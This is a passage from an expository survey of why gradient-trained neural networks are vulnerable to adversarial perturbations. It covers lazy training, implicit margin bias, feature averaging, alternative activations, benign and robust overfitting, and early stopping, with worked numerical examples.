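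Under both results, robust fitting still requires high capacity. Gao and colleagues also proved that a class of models able to fit the perturbed versions of any n examples must be rich enough to label some set of about nd points in every possible way. A class that can do this for at most about n · log n points is enough to fit n ordinary examples.

### What the random start leaves behind

If the random initial function makes the network vulnerable, removing it should help even when training stays lazy. Dohmatob and Bietti separate the effect of the initial function from that of lazy training in a model with quadratic targets and unlimited data. When the target treats all directions alike and the network has half as many units as inputs, a fully trained network has a relative error of 1/2 and a relative sensitivity of 1/2. A neural tangent model, which is linear in the kernel's features and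 leaves out the initial function, has the same values, so learning the features does not improve robustness in this case.

Adding the initial function back leaves the test error unchanged, because training compensates for it on average, but it raises the sensitivity by exactly that of the untrained network. In simulations with 450 inputs and a million examples, this made little difference when the initial function was small relative to the target, but clearly harmed robustness when the two were of similar size. In this setting, the scale of the initial function therefore matters more than lazy training itself. Sensitivity here is the mean squared input gradient in a regression problem, so the conclusion may not carry over to robust accuracy in classification.

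Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Robustness in deep learning* (2022), examined how initialization interacts with width and depth. They measured how much a random perturbation within an l2 ball changes the output to first order, averaged over inputs and initial weights. For lazily trained networks with L layers, they derived an upper bound containing the term

√(L³m) · exp(−m/L³)

This term grows with width m until m = L³/2, then shrinks toward zero. For ten layers (L = 10), it peaks at 500 units and is negligible by 10,000, after which the bound no longer depends on width. Fully connected networks on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384, followed the same pattern. Earlier bounds, including the one by Boxi Wu and colleagues, kept growing with width.

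The effect of depth depends on the variance of the initial weights. With a variance of 2 divided by the number of a unit's inputs, greater depth increases the bound. With half that variance, known as LeCun initialization, each additional layer multiplies the bound by about 0.71, so going from 2 to 10 layers multiplies it by about 1/16. However, each ReLU layer with this initialization also multiplies the signal by about 0.71, so the network's outputs at the start of training shrink too. This makes the outputs less sensitive but doesn't make inputs any harder to misclassify. Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks initialized this way are also difficult to train.

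Outside the lazy regime, Zhu and colleagues found that greater width always lowered sensitivity in networks with one hidden layer, and that these networks were much less sensitive than lazy ones. Their theory covers only the early stage of training from extremely small weights. The sensitivity measure again does not account for the gap between class scores, and it uses random perturbations, so these results are better evidence of average stability than of vulnerability to an attacker.

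### Learned features can be fragile too

The main objection to blaming adversarial vulnerability on lazy training is that networks outside the lazy regime are just as easy to fool. In experiments by Loo and colleagues, standard training greatly changed the kernel of ResNet-18, yet the network ended with little or no robust accuracy. Theorists have also proved that gradient descent can be biased toward non-robust solutions even when features change.

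The perturbations that fool random or lazy networks may differ from those that fool fully trained ones. Loo and colleagues computed adversarial examples for the kernel at initialization, and these did not fool the fully trained ResNet-18 at all. A theorem about random or lazy networks can therefore be correct but describe a different weakness from the one practical classifiers have.

Wang and colleagues claim only that a network cannot be robust if it stays too close to its random initialization, and the objection does not refute this. Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments on CIFAR-10 provide some support for the claim. They replaced a network with its linear approximation at the start of adversarial training, after 25 epochs or after 50, and continued training the approximation on adversarial examples. The earlier they made the replacement, the larger the final gap between clean and robust accuracy.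 Letting the features change for longer seems to help, provided the training examples lead the network to learn robust features. After 100 epochs in which its features were free to change, ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 51.8% when trained on PGD examples and close to zero when trained on clean images.

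## Which solution gradient descent settles on

A network with more parameters than it needs can fit the training data with many settings of its weights, and these can differ greatly in robustness. Gradient descent reaches only some of them, though the loss does not explicitly favour those. Researchers call this preference implicit bias. For networks whose features change during training, the best-known result is about the direction in which the weights grow.

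### Where the weights are heading

The result applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. A ReLU network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

is homogeneous with power 2. Doubling every weight and constant quadruples the output but changes no labels, so the labels depend only on the direction of the full weight vector θ.

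The logistic and exponential losses never reach zero, so once the network classifies every training example correctly, the weights grow without limit. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that their direction nevertheless settles down under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It converges to a stationary point of this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

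Each label yᵢ is 1 or −1. The best solution has the smallest weights that still give every example an output of at least 1 with the correct sign, so it has the largest output margin for its weight length. Examples with small outputs determine the direction of the weights, because under the exponential loss an example with output 20 has about 1/22,000 of the influence of one with output 10.

A stationary point need not be the best solution, even locally, but its hidden units have a specific form:

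wⱼ = vⱼ · Σ λᵢ yᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ

The factor aᵢⱼ is 1 if example i switches unit j on, 0 if it does not, and possibly a value in between at the threshold. The coefficient λᵢ is never negative and is zero for examples whose output exceeds 1 in magnitude. Each unit's weights are therefore a combination of training inputs.

### A large margin in a fragile network

For a linear classifier w · x, the distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the output divided by the length of w. The smallest weights that give outputs of at least 1 therefore also give the largest l2 distance. In a network with a hidden layer, minimizing the weights can conflict with maximizing the distance.

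Suppose the data form k = 100 tight clusters in d = 10,000 dimensions. The cluster centres μⱼ are perpendicular and have length √d = 100, and half of them are positive. Centres with different labels are 141 apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations longer than 70.7 at all of them. Consider three networks that output exactly 1 or −1 at every centre:

- **Averaging:** ReLU(Σ₊ μⱼ · x / d) − ReLU(Σ₋ μⱼ · x / d), where the sums run over the positive and the negative centres
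- **Separate units:** Σ yⱼ · ReLU(μⱼ · x / d)
- **Separate units with a threshold:** Σ yⱼ · ReLU(2μⱼ · x / d − 1)

| Network | Hidden units | Perturbation that brings the output to zero | Squared weight length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Separate units | 100 | 14 | 2 |
| Separate units with a threshold | 100 | 50 | 200 |

The last column gives the smallest squared length for each network after rescaling its units in ways that leave the function unchanged.

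An attack on the averaging network at a positive centre subtracts 0.01 times every positive centre and adds 0.01 times every negative one. The first unit's output falls from 1 to 0.5 and the second's rises from 0 to 0.5. The perturbation has 100 perpendicular parts of length 1, so its total length is √100 = 10, or √(d/k) in general. A slightly longer perturbation in this direction flips the label.

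Separate units hardly help without the threshold, because at a positive centre all 50 negative units are on the verge of switching on, and the attacker can raise them all at once. With the threshold, a negative unit stays off until the perturbation contains half of that unit's centre. The output then stays positive for every perturbation shorter than 50, and it cannot become negative for any perturbation shorter than 70.7, the most any classifier could achieve.

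The margin problem ranks these networks in the opposite order. Averaging needs the smallest weights because one unit covers 50 clusters. The threshold greatly increases the size of the weights because the constant −1 is 50 times as large as the length of the unit's input weight vector.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) compares networks of separate units with and without a threshold on d perpendicular training points. The network with the threshold withstands perturbations of length up to √d/2, while a perturbation of length 2√2 flips the other network's classification, however large d is.

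### Why every stationary point is fragile

The example shows that small weights can go with fragility, but not that training ends at a fragile network. Vardi and colleagues proved that it does under certain conditions. Their argument has four steps:

1. The training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and both labels are common. This limits the number of examples n to at most about d/3, and to fewer if the inputs are less close to perpendicular.
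2. A robust network exists. It has one hidden unit with a threshold for each training example, and changing any of its training labels takes a perturbation proportional to √d.
3. If gradient flow drives the loss to zero, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the margin problem.
4. At every such point, a single perturbation of length about √(d/n) flips the label of every training example.

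The perturbation in the last step is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, subtracted from positive examples and added to negative ones. The proof first shows that the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 on every training example. If an example's output were larger in magnitude, its coefficient λᵢ would be 0, so its output would have to come from other examples, which overlap with it only slightly. At least one of those would then need a coefficient so large that its own output would also exceed 1 in magnitude. But then its coefficient would have to be 0, which is a contradiction.

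Each unit's weights are a combination of training inputs, so moving a positive example along the perturbation lowers the input to every positive unit and raises the input to every negative unit. Some negative units may be off at the start, but they can't be far below their thresholds. A short first stretch of the perturbation brings them to their thresholds, and the rest changes the output from 1 to −1.

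The width of the network does not appear in this result, so a lack of capacity cannot be the cause. The initial weights do not matter either, as long as training reaches zero loss. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it also fools every other network with one hidden layer that training might reach. This is consistent with observations that, in real networks, some perturbations work on many images and some carry over from one network to another.

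The theorem applies only to robustness on the training examples, and only when there are fewer examples than dimensions. In experiments on random points with random labels, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 for d = 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest output, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the network's classification of all of these. With d examples, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

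In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both limits by replacing perpendicular examples with nearly perpendicular clusters. They proved that if the training set has about k · (ln d)² examples, every stationary point classifies new inputs almost perfectly, yet adding the same perturbation of length about √(d/k) changes the classification of almost all of them. A network with one unit per cluster is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length √d/8. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example also withstands perturbations of that length. The trained network's fragility is therefore hard to attribute to the data.

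The theorem's conditions are hard to meet at the size of real images. With perpendicular centres and points typically about 1 away from their centre, they allow only 9 clusters at d = 3,072. If the noise is as long as the centres, even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions. The conditions also imply that a single linear classifier separates almost all the data. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, including cases where no linear classifier would work.

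### What the hidden units learn

These proofs show that the final network is fragile, but not how training produces it. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) follows gradient descent step by step on perpendicular clusters, starting from very small weights and training only the hidden layer. It proves that every positive unit ends up pointing at nearly the average of the positive centres, and every negative unit at nearly the average of the negative ones. The network is then essentially the averaging network of the example, however many units it has. Its clean accuracy is nearly perfect, but its robust accuracy is close to zero at a perturbation budget of order √(d/k).

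This result holds after a finite number of steps, whereas the margin theorem describes a limit that training may approach extremely slowly. The result requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which for ten clusters means ten billion dimensions if the constant is 1. The effect does not seem to need so many, since in a simulation with ten clusters and d = 3,072, each unit was about equally aligned with all five centres of its class.

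More detailed labels change which solution gradient descent finds. Li and colleagues trained a similar network to name the cluster of each input, then added up the predicted probabilities separately for the positive and negative clusters. Each group of units learns the centre of a single cluster, and the combined classifier withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d, the largest order possible.

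The training labels only partly explain robustness, because a network can identify every cluster correctly and still be fragile. Li and colleagues constructed such a network, in which each cluster's unit mixes that cluster's centre with the sum of all the centres in its class. Training on cluster labels with gradient descent instead produces a network in which the highest-scoring cluster largely determines the answer, so an attacker can no longer add up small increases across 50 clusters. In the example above, the attacker has to raise one wrong cluster's score above the correct cluster's, which takes a perturbation of about 70.7.

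To test this on images, Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and split the MNIST digits into even and odd. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two groups and another on the original ten classes, then used both to predict the group. The network trained on ten classes was more robust to l2 PGD attacks on both datasets.

The experiment supports the idea that coarse labels can make a network more fragile, but it doesn't show how much of the fragility of ordinary networks comes from averaging features. Standard CIFAR-10 training already uses all ten labels, and the resulting networks still have almost no robust accuracy. Networks might also average features within a class, such as those of different dog breeds. Li and colleagues conjecture that deep networks combine features in more complicated ways than a simple average.

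### Directions without data

Networks can also be fragile in directions along which the training inputs do not vary. Melamed and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer whose training inputs all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The loss gradient for a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so gradient updates cannot change the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace. This part keeps its random initial value, and the network remains roughly as sensitive in those directions as before training.

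A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the inputs have 3,072 dimensions, of which the data use half, and the initial weights have variance 1/3,072. The perpendicular part of each unit's weights then has a length of about 0.71. If half of the m units are active and their output weights are ±1/√m at random, the output has a slope of about

√(m/2) · (1/√m) · 0.71 = 0.5

perpendicular to the data, at any width. An attacker could bring a score of 5 to zero with a perturbation of about length 10, while the input itself has a length of about 55 if its entries are of size 1. (This assumes that the perturbation switches few units on or off.)

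Smaller initial weights reduce the slope in proportion. Weight decay also reduces it, because it shrinks the perpendicular part of the weights at every step and no gradient restores it. The margin theorem does not cover this weakness because it describes the limit of training, a stationary point where every unit's weights are a combination of training inputs and have no perpendicular part. During training, that part becomes negligible only once the rest of the weights have grown much larger, so a network can be fragile in these directions for a long time before it approaches the limit.

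Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, but MNIST digits come close because their border pixels hardly vary. Training barely changes the weights attached to those pixels.

### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, reply that the bias toward fragile solutions depends on the architecture. They replaced each ReLU unit's output with

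ReLU(w · x)^q / ‖w‖^(q−1)

With q = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU unit. For larger q, the output shrinks faster as the angle between the input and the weights grows. At q = 3, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of the output of an ordinary ReLU.

This changes what the units learn early in training, when the weights are still tiny and mainly change direction. Every positive centre that activates an ordinary positive unit pulls it equally, so the unit turns towards their average. With q = 3, the pull of each centre is proportional to the squared cosine of its angle with the unit. A centre with cosine 0.6 pulls four times as hard as one with cosine 0.3, and this advantage grows as the unit turns towards it, so the unit tends to end up at a single centre.

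Raising the outputs to a power q also provides the robustness that came from the threshold in the earlier example. If an attacker divides a perturbation of fixed length equally among 50 negative centres instead of using one, the total response of the negative units is multiplied by 50^(1 − q/2). For q = 1 it is about seven times larger, for q = 2 it is unchanged, and for q = 3 it is about seven times smaller.

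Min and Vidal proved that, with centres of length 1, the averaging classifier fails at perturbations slightly above 1/√k, while a classifier with one centre per unit and q of at least 2 withstands any perturbation up to slightly below √2/2 ≈ 0.71. For the centres of length 100 in the example, these thresholds are 10 and 70.7.

The 2024 paper only conjectured that gradient flow reaches these two classifiers. Its supporting theorem covers the early phase of training on the exact centres, and shows that units near the average stay there when q = 1 and move away when q is 3 or more. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in a slightly different setting. Min and Vidal later proved that gradient flow with the modified activation finds a robust classifier for Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres of equal length, without training on adversarial examples.

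The activation also helped on data that do not fit the theory. Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden units to classify MNIST digits as even or odd, using ordinary initial weights and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Robust accuracy under l∞ attacks rose with the power q, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The units did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism in the theory cannot be the full explanation. Training stalls when q is very large, because almost every output and gradient is close to zero.

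### Deep networks and other optimizers

The margin theorem extends to deep homogeneous networks, but the proofs of fragility do not, because they require each hidden unit's weights to be a combination of training inputs. In a deeper layer, the weights are a combination of the previous layer's activations, which also change during training. Vardi and colleagues leave the question open for deeper networks. Residual networks do not in general meet the theorem's homogeneity condition, because doubling a layer's weights does not double the input that the network adds back to that layer's output. Frei and colleagues cite an extension of the theorem to a somewhat broader family of networks.

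The clustered examples show that standard training of deep networks can fail to find a robust solution even when one exists, the network has enough capacity and its clean accuracy is perfect. They are much less useful for predicting how robust a particular image classifier will be. We can also infer little from them about adversarial training, which would give the averaging network a high robust loss once the perturbation budget exceeded √(d/k).

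A bias towards large margins can improve robustness as well as harm it. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) trained two ReLU units on one negative example at −1 and one positive example at 1. Once both examples are classified correctly, gradient flow moves the decision boundary towards 0, the most robust position. They also warn that such guarantees may not apply to Adam, which has a different implicit bias.

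A linear example shows how much the optimizer can affect the solution. Suppose we train a linear model from zero weights on x with label 1 and −x with label −1, where x has one entry of 1 and 100 entries of 0.2. The gradient is always proportional to x, so gradient descent makes the weights proportional to x. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, makes them all equal. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, makes only the first weight nonzero.

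| Optimizer | l2 distance to the boundary | l∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.24 | 0.24 |
| Sign descent | 2.09 | 0.21 |
| Coordinate descent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three classifiers fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent finds the one most robust in the l2 norm, while coordinate descent finds one that withstands l∞ perturbations four times as large as the gradient descent solution does. So an optimizer that is best for one norm can be poor for another, which matters because the theorems about clusters use the l2 norm and most image benchmarks use l∞.

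Comparing gradient descent with random search can show whether a property comes from the optimizer or is common among the weights that fit the data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* for matrix factorization, a simplified model that learns a matrix as a product of several others. Their random search, called guess and check, draws random weights until some fit the training data. They proved that its performance on new data falls to chance level as width increases, for linear and some other activations. They also proved that its performance becomes perfect as depth increases, for linear activations with suitably normalized weights. Gradient descent performed well throughout their experiments.

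The study does not measure adversarial robustness. Repeating the comparison on clustered data would show whether averaging is typical of networks that fit such data or whether gradient descent makes it more likely. If most random fits were equally fragile, changing the optimizer would probably help less than changing the activation function or the labels.

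## How the length of training changes robustness

The margin theorem describes where the weights head if training never ends. Real training stops after a finite number of steps, and continuing it could make the network more or less robust, depending on whether the labels contain noise and on which loss the trainer minimizes.

### Clean data: a margin that improves very slowly

The two-unit network that Smorodinsky and colleagues trained on the points −1 and 1 is

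f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

The best decision boundary, at 0, gives a margin of 1. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches this margin from almost every starting point at which the exponential loss is below 0.5, but the gap between the current margin and 1 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

The logarithm comes from the loss. Once each unit responds to only one example, the output u on the positive example grows by η·exp(−u) per step, where η is the learning rate. Growth slows as u rises, so after t steps u is only about ln(ηt). The boundary is at

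(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like ln(t).

Suppose training starts from w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.2 and zero constants, with η = 0.1. The update rules then give approximately these values:

| Steps | Training loss | Boundary | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
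| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 0.0000001 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Between the last two rows, the loss falls by a factor of 10,000, but the gap to the best margin only halves. Halving the gap requires doubling ln(t), which means squaring the number of steps. The next halving would therefore take about 10¹⁶ steps.

Training also shrinks the margin before widening it. When the constants are initialized to zero, as is common, the boundary starts in the best place. The unit with the smaller output then gets larger updates and pushes the boundary away. In this example, the margin takes more than ten million steps to return to the value it had after step 10.

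In simulations with 10,000 random starts, 2,368 runs reached a small loss. In about a tenth of these runs, the numerator settled at 1 or more, so the denominator must reach about 100 for the margin to come within 0.01 of the best. At the simulations' learning rate of 0.05, that would take on the order of 10⁴⁴ steps.

In the example, the slow recovery helps only an attacker whose perturbation budget exceeds about 0.8, because the margin never falls much below that. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to recover no faster, because the same dynamics can arise in part of a larger network, but they did not prove this. For linear classifiers, methods that enlarge the steps as the loss falls close the gap much faster, but in a ReLU network such large steps might switch units off permanently.

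The last three rows of the table show delayed robustness in a small network, where robustness improves long after the network has fitted its training data. Evidence from larger networks is limited. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed a late improvement, but during adversarial training. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite two papers from 2013 for the claim that overtraining can improve robustness, but the ResNet-18 of Loo and colleagues had almost no robust accuracy after 100 epochs of standard training.

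### Noisy data: when to stop

A network trained for long enough on noisy labels also fits the noise. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) compared stopping early with training to the end for regression with very wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime, where the neural tangent kernel (NTK) stays fixed. The networks start with an output of zero, so a random initial function does not contribute to their vulnerability.

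Their adversarial risk is the squared difference between the prediction at the worst perturbed input and the true value at the original input, averaged over inputs and training sets. Let β be the smoothness of the true function, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The lowest worst-case risk that any method can guarantee is of order

ε^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

The term with ε comes from the true function itself, so even someone who knew the function exactly would have this error. If β is at least 1, moving the input by ε can change the function by an amount proportional to ε, and squaring gives ε². The term with n is the usual error of learning from n noisy examples, and it shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions. With n = 10,000, d = 10 and β = 5.5, it is about 0.008, ignoring constants. ε² is smaller than this when ε is below about 0.09, so an ε in that range doesn't change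 the order of the risk.

Hou and colleagues proved that standard training achieves this rate without adversarial examples if β is above d/2 and training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2β+d)). In the same example, the stopping time is about 120. By then, the network has fitted the patterns with large kernel eigenvalues but little of the noise.

If training continues forever, the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, the smoothest function, as the kernel measures smoothness, that passes through every noisy label. Its adversarial risk is at least a constant times

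ln(n·ε^d)

whenever n·ε^d grows without limit. This quantity is proportional to the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. The attacker can move the input onto any of them, where the prediction equals the noisy label, and will choose one with a large error. With Gaussian noise, the largest squared error among 10 examples is typically 3.4 times the noise variance. Among 100 it is 7.3 times, and among 1,000 it is 11.5 times. Each tenfold increase adds about 4, which is the logarithm in the formula.

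The harm starts before training ends, but the theorem guarantees it only after time n^(1+6/d), or about 2.5 million in the example. Experiments suggest that it can start much earlier. On two synthetic datasets and a medical one with ten variables, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose as training continued. The risk also fell and then rose for an actual network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten noisy points. The network's output was smooth at the best stopping time but had sharp peaks at the training points by the end of training.

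### Why harmless overfitting becomes harmful

Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts new clean inputs well. A model can do this by adding a very narrow spike to a good smooth estimate at each training point. Suppose 100 training points are spread over the interval from 0 to 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and each spike is 0.00001 wide. The spikes cover 0.1% of the interval and add at most about 0.00025 to the average squared error. An attacker who can shift an input by up to 0.02 can usually reach four spikes, and the tallest typically gives a squared error of about 0.5, which is 2,000 times the 0.00025 added to the average.

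Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that any estimator that fits every training label to within a constant multiple of the noise's standard deviation has an extra term in its worst-case adversarial risk. This term is of order n·ε^d when the attacker rarely reaches a training point, and of order ln(n·ε^d) when the attacker reaches many. Fitting to within a large enough multiple of √ln(n) adds no such term, but this hardly counts as fitting the labels, since the largest of n Gaussian errors is itself of that size.

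They simulated the function x³ − x with 80 noisy examples between −2 and 2. The table gives the median squared error without an attack and with a budget of 0.05:

| Method | No attack | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.3 of each training label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
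| ReLU network with the smallest weights, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The second method differs from the first only at the training points, so the two have the same clean error and the attack causes the whole difference between their results. The network's results varied widely between runs. More data can make an interpolating method worse, because an attack of the same size can then reach more training points with noisy labels. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

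The theory is much less informative about photographs. It assumes that inputs fill the whole cube [0, 1]^d, and under that assumption the risk stops converging once the budget reaches about n^(−1/d). For n = 50,000, this threshold is 0.00002 in one dimension and 0.34 in ten. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is 0.996, far above the usual budget of 8/255. Unless images lie close to a surface of very few dimensions, an attacker with that budget cannot reach the spikes of other training images, and the vulnerability of image classifiers needs another explanation.

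### Many weak features

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies linear models with more features than examples, where an attacker does not have to move an input to a training point. Suppose there are 100 examples with noise variance 1, and a million weak features that each have variance 0.000001. The smallest weights that fit the noise through these features have a squared length of about 100. On a new clean input, they add an error variance of only 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001, because the weak features hardly vary. But the weights have a length of about 10, so an l2 perturbation of length 0.1 along them changes the prediction by about 0.1 × 10 = 1.

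Hao and Zhang proved that, under conditions that make overfitting benign and with enough noise, the clean risk goes to zero as n grows while the adversarial risk goes to infinity. They found a similar result for lazily trained networks with one hidden layer. Under further conditions, penalizing large weights cannot make both risks small, whatever the strength of the penalty. Hou and colleagues got a better result from early stopping because they kept the dimension fixed and assumed a smooth target.

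This explosion occurs only if the data are noisy. Without noise, the minimum-norm weights that fit the data are a projection of the true weights, so their norm can't exceed that of the true weights. Hao and Zhang conclude that a model that interpolates noiseless data is robust whenever the true function is.

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, seem to contradict them. They also studied linear regression, with Gaussian inputs and an attacker who can only move an input in directions that leave its true value unchanged. Let P be the squared error of the learned weights along the true weight vector, and O the squared length of their part perpendicular to it. If the true vector has length 1, the adversarial risk is

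P + (1 + ε²)·O + √(8ε²·O·(P + O)/π)

The clean risk is P + O. With twice as many dimensions as examples, the interpolant has P = O = 0.25, so its clean risk is 0.50, and at ε = 0.4 its adversarial risk is about 0.77. Multiplying all its weights by 0.8 raises P to 0.36 and lowers O to 0.16, so the clean risk rises to 0.52, but the adversarial risk falls to 0.73. The scaled model fits the data less well but is more robust, even though every label is correct.

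The two results are compatible because their standards for robustness differ. The noiseless interpolant is robust in the sense that its risk stays bounded, and Donhauser and colleagues showed only that a penalized model does better. Hao and Zhang call the effect mild, and in this calculation it is about 5%. Donhauser and colleagues also trained small neural networks to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST, after removing doubtful images. The networks they stopped training early were more robust than those they trained to convergence.

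### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training fits whole balls around the training examples, but training for too long can still reduce robustness on test data, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and lowered the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling. At the same l∞ budget, robust test error rose by 6.6 points on SVHN and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at half the budget, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, though the final value varied a lot from epoch to epoch.

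Accounting for training length changed how researchers compare training methods. TRADES had appeared clearly better than PGD training, with a reported robust error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early on the same architecture and measured 42.3% under the same attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

The usual remedies for overfitting helped less than stopping early. These are robust test errors for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, each with its best setting:

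| Remedy | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Weight decay | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (masking a patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The right-hand column gives the error with early stopping, where the network was chosen using the held-out images. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping alone, and it still had to be combined with early stopping because the error fluctuated strongly late in training. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the rise in error, and their minimum error was higher.

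Using a smaller network does not solve the problem either. Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths, and the gap between best and final error remained at every large width. Wider networks had lower error both at their best and at the end of training. Longer training and more parameters both make it easier to fit the training set, but they affect robustness differently.

Most later remedies have been forms of regularization, such as the penalty Dong and colleagues placed on changes in the network's predictions. Another approach is to avoid reusing data. Bartoldson and colleagues did not reuse most of their synthetic images, so the network had little opportunity to memorize them.

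### Why adversarial training loses what it gained

Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li, who had shown that a network needs relatively few extra parameters to memorize the balls around its training examples, also found that a small convolutional network gradually memorized the noise in individual adversarial examples during training, which does not help on new images. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, object that this does not explain why a network loses robustness it already had. They extended the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to adversarial training and concluded that very wide networks eventually return to the solution standard training would have reached.

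This can happen because of how they model the attack. The attacker follows the gradient of a squared loss for a fixed time and isn't confined to a fixed ball. In the linearized network, this multiplies the error on each training example by some factor. If the factor is 2, a clean error of 1 becomes 2 under attack, and 0.01 becomes 0.02. Adversarial training therefore changes how fast the network fits each example, which matters a great deal halfway through training. Once the clean error is zero, however, the attack has no gradient to follow and training stops. In a lazy network with a fixed kernel, only one function that training can reach fits all the clean labels, so standard and adversarial training both end at that function.

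A real attacker with a fixed budget does not become weaker in this way. PGD from a random start can still raise the loss around an example that the network fits exactly, so Fu and Wang's theory probably overstates how much robustness is lost. Consistent with this, Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still classified almost half the attacked test images correctly after full training, whereas a network given standard training classifies almost none correctly. Fu and Wang also leave out changes in the features, although adversarial training changes them considerably in ordinary networks.

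Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that some overfitted networks, which fit the adversarial training examples almost perfectly, still have low robust error on new inputs if the data are of good quality and the classes are well separated. The network capacity needed depends on how smooth the target function is. The proof constructs these networks directly, so it does not show that training would find them.

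### Reconciling the three cases

Adding a third training point at −0.9, wrongly labelled positive, to the two-point example connects the clean and noisy cases. While the boundary is near 0, the network misclassifies this point but is robust around the other two. Any classifier that fits all three labels must change its prediction between −1 and −0.9, so the wrong label reduces the largest possible margin from 1 to 0.05. Longer training still favours a large margin, but only among classifiers that fit every label.

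Whether adversarial training fits the wrong label depends on the perturbation budget ε. At ε = 0.2, the balls around −1 and −0.9 overlap, so no network can fit both, and the wrong label may remain unfitted. At ε = 0.03, the balls are separate, and a network that trains for long enough can fit them all. CIFAR-10 is like the second case. Even its closest images with different labels are far apart compared with the usual budget, so adversarial training at that budget gives no lasting protection against label noise.

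Robust overfitting can also occur without noise. Donhauser and colleagues adversarially trained linear classifiers on correctly labelled data with eight times as many dimensions as examples, using only perturbations that never crossed the true boundary. Robust test error still rose as they weakened the penalty towards zero. In the limit, this produces the classifier with the largest robust margin on the training set. The same kind of solution was ideal for the two points at −1 and 1, but there the margin was measured at the training points themselves. With few examples in many dimensions, enlarging the smallest margin forces the classifier to use many irrelevant features, which make it easier to attack on new inputs.

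The training loss falls in all these cases, so a trainer cannot use it to decide when to stop. Clean error on held-out data can also mislead. In Peng and Yang's simulation, the second method had the same clean error as the method that left the noise unfitted, but its error under attack was three times as high. Measuring robust error on held-out examples reveals the difference, and Rice and colleagues needed only 1,000 images to find a stopping point within 0.2 percentage points of the best.
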